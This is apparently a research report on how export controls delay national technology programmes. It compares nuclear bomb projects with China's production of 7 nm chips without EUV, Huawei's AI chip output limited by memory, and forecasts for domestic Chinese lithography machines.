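The network is evidence of how much smuggled help speeds up a programme. Without export controls, a buyer could get current machines from the manufacturer, with instructions, spare parts and someone to install them. What Khan sold was poor partly because of the controls. Open sales might therefore still have saved his customers a lot of time, although the Libyan crates suggest that some buyers would have wasted openly sold equipment too.

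### How controls and mismanagement combine

Badly run states are often the ones that most need imports, because their own engineers take longer to make a substitute. In that case controls and mismanagement multiply each other. A simple model shows how:

Years to first bomb = mismanagement factor × (7 + extra years of work caused by controls)

The seven years are the average for the early projects, and a well-run project has a factor of 1. If the total is 17 years, the average for the later successes, the factor depends only on what one assumes about the extra work.

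| Extra work for a well-run project (years) | Mismanagement factor | Time without controls (years) | Delay caused by controls (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 17.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 13.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 11.9 | 5.1 |

Kemp's average of two years to develop a centrifuge makes two years of extra work a reasonable assumption. Controls would then delay a well-run project by two years and a badly run one by 3.8. Mismanagement alone would add 6.2 years, so mismanagement and controls together would add ten. Of those ten years, 1.8 arise only when both problems are present. They count here as delay caused by controls, because they would not have arisen without them.

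The 3.8-year estimate is probably too high, because the model assumes that all the extra work is on the critical path and ignores smuggling. With the alternative dates and without North Korea's freeze, the later average is 12.7 years and the delay falls to 2.8. The model also assumes that a badly run state could have used the imports, but Montgomery observes that the states seeking help are often the least able to benefit from it. Denying Libya parts that it would have left in their crates did not delay its programme. The main reason the estimate might be too low is that some countries may need much longer than two years to replace their suppliers, and North Korea may have needed as many as six.

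One to three years is a reasonable estimate of how long export controls delayed a programme that began after 1970 and eventually produced a bomb. This is consistent with the one to two years that seem likely for Pakistan. The delay could be anywhere from zero to five years, but attributing the full ten years to controls would ignore the mismanagement that Hymans documents and the North Korean freeze. A well-run industrial country would probably lose no more than two years, because it could develop the machines itself in about that time.

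## How China makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV, and how many

Chinese chipmakers responded to the ban on EUV machines by getting more out of the older machines they could still buy. This was quicker than developing their own EUV machines, the way a country that cannot buy centrifuges can develop its own. Since 2022, SMIC has sold 7 nm chips made without EUV. The ban was never likely to prevent this, because TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018.

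### What one exposure can print

Engineers describe how tightly a chip's lines are packed by their pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. Half of that distance, the half-pitch, is roughly the width of a line. A standard rule of optics gives the smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure:

Smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

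The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus on the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but the water in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else that affects sharpness, such as the design of the mask that carries the pattern. Chipmakers try to lower k1, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
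|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Typical k1 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| Smallest half-pitch | 40 nm | 16 nm |
| Smallest pitch | 80 nm | 33 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than deep-ultraviolet light, but the lines it prints are only about two and a half times finer, because EUV machines focus a much narrower cone of light and chipmakers have not pushed k1 as low.

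Only part of a SMIC chip needs finer lines than one DUV exposure can print. For the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner cut open a Huawei phone chip made on SMIC's newest process and measured its wiring (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). The four lowest layers of wiring have pitches of 32.5 to 44 nm. The next three are at 80 to 82 nm, about the limit of a single exposure.

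### Multipatterning and its costs

Multipatterning produces finer lines than the lithography machine can print directly. In the version SMIC appears to use, the machine first prints lines at a pitch of, say, 80 nm. Other machines coat the lines with a thin film, etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line, and then remove the original lines. Two thin lines of film remain for each original line, so the pitch falls to 40 nm. Repeating the coating, etching and removal on the new lines halves the pitch again.

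The second and third layers of wiring in SMIC's chip have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which are consistent with one round of doubling. The lowest layer, at 32.5 nm, needs two. With only one round, SMIC would have to print the original lines at a pitch of 65 nm, which would require a k1 of 0.23, below the physical limit. With two rounds, it can start from 130 nm, which it can print comfortably. An EUV machine could print nearly the same pitch as the lowest layer's in one exposure.

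Making 7 nm chips without EUV takes more machine time. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, reports that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps and that about a dozen of the most critical layers need two to four exposures each on DUV machines. It estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion-machine hours per wafer as TSMC, which uses EUV. The estimate excludes the time that the extra films and etching take on other machines.

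Alignment is harder too, because each exposure must line up with the ones before it. ASML's best immersion machines are accurate to about 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. That is already about 15% of the width of SMIC's finest lines. An analyst quoted in Lee (2026), *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, says the extra steps make alignment errors, defects and low yields more likely than with EUV.

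Low yields hurt AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working dies (the pieces of silicon cut from it) shrinks exponentially with their area:

Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from the research group Epoch AI, 70% of the dies for a Huawei phone chip work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of the largest possible AI dies would work. The table extends this example to Huawei's Ascend AI chips, ignoring incomplete dies at the wafer's edge.

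| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 | 70% | 360 |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | about 400 | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | about 665 | 18% | 19 |
| Largest practical die | about 800 | 12% | 11 |

The 70% is an assumption, since SMIC does not publish its yields. But Huawei also seems to have considered how die size affects yield. The Ascend 950's dies are much smaller than the 910C's, and Epoch AI attributes this to yield, because Huawei had to rely more on SMIC and less on dies from TSMC.

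The most commonly quoted figures are a yield as low as 20% and a cost 40–50% above TSMC's. AEI repeats them from a March 2025 news report. They refer to a 5 nm process that SMIC was still developing, so they are poor evidence about its 7 nm chips.

In the earlier SemiAnalysis report *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) could say only that yields were "rumored to be poor". They thought SMIC's advanced fabs would lose money without subsidies, but that the subsidies were tiny compared with what China had spent on electric cars, steel and solar panels. High costs alone are therefore unlikely to stop production.

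### SMIC's nodes and TSMC's

SMIC says little about its advanced processes, so most of the dates come from firms that buy Huawei's products and take the chips apart. SMIC's three generations of 7 nm technology are called N+1, N+2 and N+3. The last row of this table is a forecast.

| SMIC process | First known product | TSMC's nearest equivalent | SMIC's lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | 2022 | N7, 2018 | 4 |
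| N+2 | August 2023, Kirin 9000s phone chip | N7, 2018 | 5 |
| N+3 | Late 2025, Kirin 9030 phone chip | N6, 2020 | 5 |
| N+4 | By late 2028 | N5, 2020 | Up to 8 |

TSMC made 7 nm chips without EUV in its N7 process. According to Ahmad and Wagner, TSMC first used EUV in N7+, a later version. SMIC was therefore following a method that TSMC had already proved, with the same kind of machine.

N+2 became famous through Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, in which the teardown firm TechInsights found a chip made with the process in August 2023. Rumours of a 5 nm successor continued for the next two years. In June 2025 TechInsights examined a Huawei laptop that supposedly contained a 5 nm chip and found another N+2 chip instead (*Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology*, 2025).

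N+3 appeared in the Kirin 9030, the chip in the Mate 80 Pro Max phone. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) described it as an improved 7 nm process, with features significantly larger than those of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Its later and more detailed study, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, repeated that judgement.

Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3, against 107.7 million on TSMC's N6, which does use EUV. SMIC got some of this density from cleverer layout, for example by placing an electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor. The finest wires on N+3 are about 10% closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop chips, but this is true of only one layer, and Ahmad and Wagner call their headline about it "cherry picked".

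Equal density has not produced equal performance. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro performs like the chips in flagship Android phones from three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power processor cores is 20% faster than Huawei's best core at whole-number arithmetic and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Apple uses much newer TSMC processes, and Huawei's core designs are also a few generations old, so this comparison does not show how much performance is lost to multipatterning.

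The table gives the dates when products appeared, but production may have started earlier. Patel and his co-authors wrote in October 2024 that Huawei was already having AI dies made on both N+2 and N+3. If so, SMIC was running N+3 about four years after TSMC introduced N6.

Huawei's newest chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out on 7 September 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026). It uses a technique called LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits and connects them vertically. Huawei says this raises density without a finer manufacturing process, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026).

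Huawei reports a 54% increase in transistor density, but it counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one, so the figure cannot be compared with TSMC's for a single layer. According to Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, a teardown found that the lower layer is mostly memory and input-output circuits. Huawei may therefore be stacking less of the processor itself than the name LogicFolding suggests.

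The cheaper phones in Huawei's Mate 90 series, launched on 1 October, use the Kirin 9030 and 9035 instead, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026). Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until 2030.

SMIC can still shrink its transistors a little. Ahmad and Wagner think that a future N+4 could match the density of TSMC's N5 without EUV, though more layers would need two rounds of doubling and SMIC would probably take longer to develop it than it took to develop N+3. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 in an AI chip due in late 2028, when TSMC's N5 will be eight years old. A phone chip might use it sooner.

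### What the five-year gap leaves out

The usual figure for China's lag, "approximately 5 years", comes from *Fab Whack-A-Mole*. Patel and colleagues based it on the gap between TSMC's N7 in 2018 and SMIC's N+2 in 2023. They also mentioned TSMC's N5 of 2020, which SMIC had not matched when they wrote.

SMIC was behind TSMC before the controls began, so they can't account for the whole gap. It started making 14 nm chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC's comparable 16 nm process, and neither process needs EUV. If SMIC had stayed four years behind, it would have reached 7 nm in 2022, the year its N+1 process appeared. This rough comparison suggests that the EUV ban delayed SMIC's first 7 nm chips by about zero to one year.

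The same counterfactual gives a different answer for 5 nm, a delay of up to four years. A company four years behind TSMC would have reached 5 nm in 2024, and SMIC may not reach it until 2028. The calculation is crude because it assumes the gap would have stayed the same. China was spending heavily on its chip industry, which might have narrowed the gap, but each new generation is harder than the last, which might have widened it.

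Huawei, SMIC's main customer, has fared worse than the five-year figure suggests. In 2020 TSMC was making Huawei's Kirin 9000 on its 5 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. The Kirin 9030 came out five years later on a coarser process. But that setback came from the American restrictions on Huawei itself, which ended its access to TSMC, and would have happened even if SMIC had owned EUV machines.

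Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, based on its assessment that the Ascend 950 of 2026 has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. If so, four years is, if anything, too short. The gap in chip performance can differ from the gap in manufacturing because a designer can make up for larger transistors by putting more silicon in each package.

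None of these figures takes account of how many chips China can make.

### China's stock of lithography machines

AEI puts China's fleet at "several hundred" immersion DUV machines, but no exact count is public. AEI's estimate of China's purchases in 2024 is better documented. ASML shipped 129 of the relevant machines worldwide that year. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, reports that Chinese buyers took 70% of ASML's immersion sales in 2024. That is about 90 machines, worth $5–7 billion.

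The much larger figure of about 1,400 ASML machines in China includes older kinds of lithography machine and instruments that only measure wafers. ASML's China president gave that figure in 2023, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). Immersion machines made in China add only a handful so far.

Most of these purchases were legal, because only particular companies are barred from buying the less advanced immersion machines. Even that restriction is easy to get round. Patel and his co-authors describe two SMIC fabs joined by an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One fab was on the American list of restricted companies, and the other could import equipment because it officially made only older kinds of chip.

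China still depends on ASML to maintain its lithography machines. According to CNAS, the machines need servicing by the company about every six months, and without it the fleet would degrade significantly within a year. The MATCH Act would ban this servicing as well as new sales.

AEI calculates that one machine could make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year, and concludes that the 90 bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm wafers. This is a theoretical ceiling, since it would require every machine to run at 275 wafers an hour, nonstop, all year. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) conservatively estimate SMIC's actual capacity at 7 nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The 2026 figure equals 720,000 wafers a year.

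SMIC's real capacity is far below what one year's purchases of immersion lithography machines could support on paper, because Chinese fabs use many of these machines for older kinds of chip and an advanced fab also needs dozens of other kinds of equipment. Counting lithography machines would therefore overestimate China's output of AI chips.

### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Some estimates for 2026 count dies and others count finished chips, which makes them look closer than they are. An Ascend 910C or 950 contains two processor dies. AEI says China's machines will "almost certainly" be capable of printing 1.6 million high-end dies in 2026, which was Huawei's target and is enough for 800,000 of these chips. AEI is judging what the machines can produce, not forecasting what Huawei will sell.

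| Year | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 chips | *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* |
| 2025 | 805,000 chips | *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* |
| 2025 | 800,000 chips | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | Capacity for at least 1.6 million dies | AEI |
| 2026 | 250,000–300,000 chips, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* |
| 2026 | 1.5 million chips, with memory from all sources | Epoch AI |

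AEI is probably right that SMIC could print the dies. With the yields in the earlier example, 1.6 million working dies would take about 84,000 wafers (12% of SMIC's estimated capacity for the year) at the size of the 910C, or 26,000 (4%) at the size of the 950. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis also said in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that even a "paltry 20%" yield would allow millions of Ascend chips.

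The estimates for 2025 agree well, but they are a poor guide to Chinese manufacturing because, according to AEI, most of the chips Huawei shipped that year used dies made by TSMC. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies through an intermediary, in breach of the controls.

### The memory limit

Huawei's chip output in 2026 depends mainly on its supply of high-bandwidth memory. The United States announced export controls on this memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. In those weeks Samsung sent China seven million stacks. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had built up 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips.

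They expected this foreign stock to run out around the end of 2025, after which Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main memory maker. They thought CXMT would produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They calculated that Huawei could produce more than five million if there were enough memory for every advanced die SMIC could make.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is at least five times higher, although the two estimates are close for Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI thinks will supply 240,000 chips. The difference comes from the other 1.26 million chips. Epoch AI expects 750,000 of these to be Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory, 430,000 to use the remaining foreign stock and memory smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 to use newly smuggled memory.

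Patel and his co-authors had thought the slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei used it in a chip with half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei designed the chip for the stage of running a model that involves the most arithmetic and depends least on memory speed.

Epoch AI's total is the more believable of the two for 2026 because it is more recent and includes a chip that Huawei is known to be producing. It also matches Huawei's plans as the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. The smuggling figures are the weakest part, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative.

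Even 1.5 million Huawei chips provide little compute compared with Nvidia's output. Epoch AI counts them as equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents Nvidia produced in the same year. AEI puts China's capacity at 1–2% of that of the whole American-led chip industry.

Huawei's output could also fall once the foreign memory runs out. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028, roughly the same as in 2026. The figure would be higher if Huawei made more chips with slower memory or if smuggling increased. If Chinese memory production grows very fast, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is still less than Nvidia's output in 2026.

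### Did the EUV ban work?

AEI researchers Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) observe that the ban has held, but that Huawei is about to produce millions of advanced AI chips (*In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*).

People who think the ban failed can point to three generations of 7 nm chips in three years. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to another chipmaker, Hua Hong, which makes restrictions aimed at SMIC alone less useful. They also report that Huawei designed its recent chips without the leading American design software, which it cannot buy.

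Those who think export controls work can argue that the chips are few, expensive and years behind. Ahmad and Wagner found progress, but conclude that China is not closing the gap with TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

China's 7 nm chips are weak evidence that the EUV ban has failed, because TSMC did not need EUV to make 7 nm chips either. Chips at 5 nm and below are a better test of the ban, because multipatterning becomes much harder at those sizes. SMIC has not yet matched the 5 nm process that TSMC introduced in 2020, which suggests that the ban is working.

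In 2026, the controls on high-bandwidth memory reduce Huawei's output of AI chips more than the lack of EUV does, because SMIC could print several times more dies than Huawei can find memory for. The memory controls would have reduced output further if they had taken effect on the day Washington announced them. Chinese officials seem to agree that memory is the bigger problem. According to Patel, Kourabi and their co-authors, they asked Washington to relax the memory controls in the 2025 trade talks but did not ask for lithography machines.

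## Forecasting when China will make its own lithography machines

A ban on selling lithography machines to China holds back Chinese chipmakers only until they can get adequate machines at home. Forecasts for when China will have its own EUV machines range from 2027 to 2044. They differ partly in what counts as having a machine, because a prototype can work many years before a factory can rely on it.

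### Commercial use as the milestone

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), one of the few detailed public forecasts, estimates when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use. That means chipmakers using Chinese immersion DUV machines to make 7 nm chips in quantity, or Chinese EUV machines to make chips at 5 nm and below in quantity. A machine that produces the right light, or prints a few good chips in a laboratory, does not count. Large-scale commercial use is the right milestone for judging export controls, because a prototype adds almost nothing to the number of AI chips China can make.

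A prototype can take many years to reach commercial use. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin commercial production with its machines until 2019, thirteen years later. Iran's IR-2m centrifuge took less time, moving from the first small test groups to the main plant in about four years.

### The base rate from ASML

A base rate is a forecast that starts from how long similar projects took and ignores, for the moment, anything special about the present one. For lithography machines it looks like this:

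China's date = year of China's prototype + years ASML took from a similar machine to commercial production

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relied on anonymous sources, reports that a team in Shenzhen completed an EUV prototype in early 2025. Adding the thirteen years ASML took after its own prototype gives 2038.

The forecast depends heavily on which ASML machine the Chinese one resembles. In this table, ASML's development always ends in 2019, and only the starting point varies.

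| ASML's machine | Year | Years until 2019 | China's date if its 2025 prototype is similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working prototype | 2001 | 18 | 2043 |
| First demonstration tools | 2006 | 13 | 2038 |
| Last demonstration tools | 2008 | 11 | 2036 |
| First full prototype | 2010 | 9 | 2034 |

Low and colleagues match the Chinese prototype to the demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008 rather than the 2010 machine, because the prototype relies mainly on foreign parts. They count to 2020, when TSMC began using EUV for 5 nm chips, because in 2019 chipmakers used it only for 7 nm. This gives an interval of 12 to 14 years and a forecast of 2037 to 2039.

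A second method checks this by comparing whole industries. Commercial development of EUV began in 1997, when a research consortium formed, and took 23 years to reach 5 nm production. China made EUV a national goal in 2015 but did little serious development until about 2021, so the same 23 years would end between 2038 and 2044. The results for both kinds of machine are below.

| Machine | What is compared | Interval in years | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
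|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Machines | 12–14 | 2025 | 2037–2039 |
| EUV | Industries | 23 | 2015 or 2021 | 2038–2044 |
| Immersion DUV | Machines | 8–11 | 2025 | 2033–2036 |
| Immersion DUV | Industries | 27–30 | 2002 or 2011 | 2032–2038 |

The first DUV forecast matches a 2025 Chinese prototype with ASML's machines from about 2007. ASML released a model capable of 7 nm in 2015, and TSMC started commercial 7 nm production in 2018. The second forecast starts from the history of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the older of China's two main lithography companies, which was founded in 2002 and sold its first DUV machine, a simpler type, around 2011. Low and colleagues conclude that any forecast should start from the late 2030s for EUV and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV, and that anyone who expects either in the 2020s needs a strong reason.

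All of this depends on the experience of ASML, the one company that succeeded. Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV but never turned it into a commercial product. A base rate from ASML alone leaves out such failures, just as the average time for successful bomb projects leaves out Libya and Iraq.

The same method would have worked well in 1945, though. Adding the Manhattan Project's three and a half years to August 1945, when the Soviet crash programme began, gives early 1949, about six months before the first Soviet test. Groves's forecast was off by more than a decade. But most later bomb projects took much longer than the first, so a follower can take longer than the pioneer even when it knows the technology is possible.

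### How much of the disagreement is wording

The earliest date comes from Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), a question on a public forecasting site. In August 2025 the median date among its 27 forecasters was November 2027, and by November 2025 it had moved to April 2028. The question asks about a "fully functional EUV lithography machine", and Low and colleagues point out that a single prototype might satisfy that wording. If the forecasters were imagining something like ASML's full prototype of 2010, a Chinese machine in 2028 would, at ASML's pace, put commercial production in about 2037, which would be consistent with the later forecasts.

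Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis probably does not disagree much either. In March 2026 he predicted that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's machines were in some sense pre-commercial for 13 years, from 2006 to 2019, so his forecast is compatible with commercial production at almost any time from the early 2030s to 2043.

ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. If he meant that this gap would stay constant, China would match the commercial production of 2019 between 2029 and 2034. If he meant that China needed another 10 to 15 years to reach that level, it would do so between 2034 and 2039. His commercial interests could bias the estimate in either direction, because a long lead reassures ASML's investors, while a short one would help him argue against further controls.

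The Swiss bank UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS analyst Francois-Xavier Bouvignies wrote that Chinese companies "seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. ASML needed another 15 years, so at the same pace China would get there in 2041.

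The most optimistic forecast comes from a crowd of forecasters that the think tank RAND surveyed in late 2024. They gave a 45% chance that a Chinese organisation would produce EUV machines capable of at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030. The question's wording cannot explain their optimism. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) excluded machines used only for research, prototypes or demonstrations. Its milestone is also close to the one Low and colleagues use, because ASML began shipping its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, only two years before commercial production. On ASML's timetable, China would reach RAND's milestone in about 2036.

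The next table converts each forecast into a date for commercial production, using ASML's history. The conversions for Metaculus and Patel assume a machine like ASML's 2010 machine.

| Forecaster | What they forecast for EUV | Their date | Equivalent date for commercial production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, November 2025 | A "fully functional" machine | 2028 | About 2037 |
| Patel, March 2026 | Pre-commercial machines | By 2030 | By about 2039 |
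| RAND crowd, November 2024 | A production machine, 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 | 45% before about 2032 |
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | China "10–15 years behind" | None given | 2029–2034 or 2034–2039 |
| UBS, September 2026 | Development of EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 | About 2041 |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use | 2037–2044 | 2037–2044 |

Except for the RAND crowd forecast and one reading of the ASML remark, the forecasts all fall in the late 2030s or slightly later. Their closeness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conversions all use the same ASML timeline.

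The RAND crowd's record also gives some reason to distrust it. The crowd gave a 37% chance that a Chinese organisation would produce immersion DUV machines capable of 140 wafers an hour before January 2026, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024). There is no public sign that any did. That single forecast is weak evidence against the crowd, but RAND also put both questions to an expert workshop. The experts put more weight on how little time China had and were slightly more accurate than the crowd, according to a summary of RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026).

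For immersion DUV, UBS expects high-volume production of machines between 2028 and 2031, and Patel expects fully Chinese machines by 2030. Low and colleagues say 2032 to 2038. Here too the milestones differ. UBS forecasts when toolmakers will build the machines in quantity, whereas Low and colleagues also require the machines to be able to make 7 nm chips. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 and took 11 more years to produce one that could make 7 nm chips.

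### China's own targets

In September 2015, the Chinese government published a technical roadmap that called for China to produce immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. China missed the DUV target by at least a year and a half. The roadmap also called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, but SMEE's sales of its 90 nm machine are still negligible.

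The current official goal is for the Shenzhen prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Even after the first working chips, commercial production would still be a long way off.

In March 2026, senior figures from SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura suggested that the industry might achieve stable production at 14 nm and trial operation of an entirely Chinese 7 nm line during the five-year plan that ends in 2030. Low and colleagues think this implies large-scale use of 7 nm DUV machines in the early 2030s, at the early end of their own forecast range. The executives called their own equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They had little reason to understate the problem, because they run the companies that would have to use the machines and were asking the government for help.

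### The machines China has now

The Shenzhen prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The Chinese team tried and failed to match that size, then built a larger machine to get more power. The prototype produces EUV light but had not made a working chip as of December 2025. Its main weakness is the optics. EUV machines focus light with mirrors that take months to make, and the team has struggled to get any as good as those the German company Carl Zeiss supplies to ASML.

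The light source is also well short of what a factory needs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes two of the leading groups. One, led by former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into useful light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. The other, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 for ASML's production machines.

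In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source and said that 90% of it was Chinese-made. According to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. Its power is a fortieth of ASML's and less than the Harbin group had already reported. The 90% figure may matter more than the power, since the Shenzhen prototype depends on imported and salvaged parts. But the figure covers only one component of a lithography machine, and the start-up decided how to calculate it.

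In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), two South Korean professors suggested reasons for the publicity. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thought it might be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to domestic pressure, because state-funded projects have to show results and prototypes attract more money. Ahn also recalled the excitement over an earlier Chinese DUV machine, but he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

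Immersion DUV is much further along. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), reports that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna has begun production with engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. The company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML deploys about 130 immersion machines in a typical year, so China's planned output for 2026 is just under 4% of ASML's.

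Twenty machines would be less than a quarter of the roughly 90 that Chinese companies bought from ASML in 2024. If Aishengna then doubled its output every year, it would make 160 in 2030. This is consistent with the UBS forecast, but it is already doubtful that Aishengna will make the first twenty. Many critical components come from Japan, and late deliveries of these limited production to about five machines this year. Japan could also restrict their export.

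The quality of the machines matters as much as their number. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase wrote that making a handful of machines is not the same as making ones a factory can use, which depends on "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". (Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lines up with the next.) Aishengna has published no figures for these. Its first customers, including SMIC, will test the machines on production lines but will not yet use them for volume output.

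### What could shorten the time

China can avoid repeating ASML's mistakes. ASML tried to make EUV light from liquid xenon before it settled on droplets of molten tin, and the reasons for the switch are now public. Decades of published research cover the rest of the basic approach. This reduces the exploration China has to do, but the mirrors are still just as hard to polish.

China has also hired people who have done the work before. Reuters found that the Shenzhen team included former ASML engineers working under false names, and that a recruitment drive begun in 2019 offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Reuters' sources said copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from ASML's machines while cameras film their desks, and those who succeed get a bonus.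 SMIC has also benefited from experienced hires, including its co-chief executive Liang Mong Song, who came from TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him.

Money constrains China less than it constrained ASML. ASML's suppliers had to believe they would eventually earn back their investment, whereas Chinese suppliers can rely on the state. The third phase of its main chip fund has about $48 billion, and the fund has named lithography as a target. Low and colleagues also expect Chinese chipmakers to want more than 100 EUV machines a year, while ASML's early customers wanted tens.

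The largest unknown is how much AI will speed up development. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which AI agents can already help to write, and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. If AI systems do much of the engineering themselves, a forecast using the base rate from the 2000s and 2010s could be years too long. AI cannot speed up everything, since somebody still has to grow, coat and test the parts. The base rate makes no allowance for AI, and Low and colleagues do not estimate its effect.

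A different kind of light source might also avoid some of ASML's difficulties. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres around, but this is still an academic project.

### What could lengthen it

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers. Some already led the world before EUV existed, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers. Many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university laboratories and have sold little. A delay in any one important part delays the whole machine. For example, Chinese companies have barely started work on the light-sensitive chemicals that EUV needs, and they supply less than 1% of the market even for the older DUV kinds.

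Toolmakers also learn by working with experienced chipmakers, and China cannot easily buy that experience. ASML improved its EUV machines over many years in the factories of TSMC, Samsung and Intel, all of which had invested in ASML. A TSMC director described TSMC's and ASML's engineers as "one team". China's SMIC has less experience, so its engineers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step caused a bad wafer. American controls on advanced etching and measuring equipment also make it harder to test an EUV machine in a Chinese fab.

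Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to try domestic lithography machines. A Chinese executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that academics had tested the machines but no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fab. SMIC has since begun testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine, and new Chinese fabs must now buy at least half their equipment domestically. The quota guarantees some sales, but SMIC may still not use Chinese machines on the layers where errors do the most damage, which is where the toolmaker would learn most.

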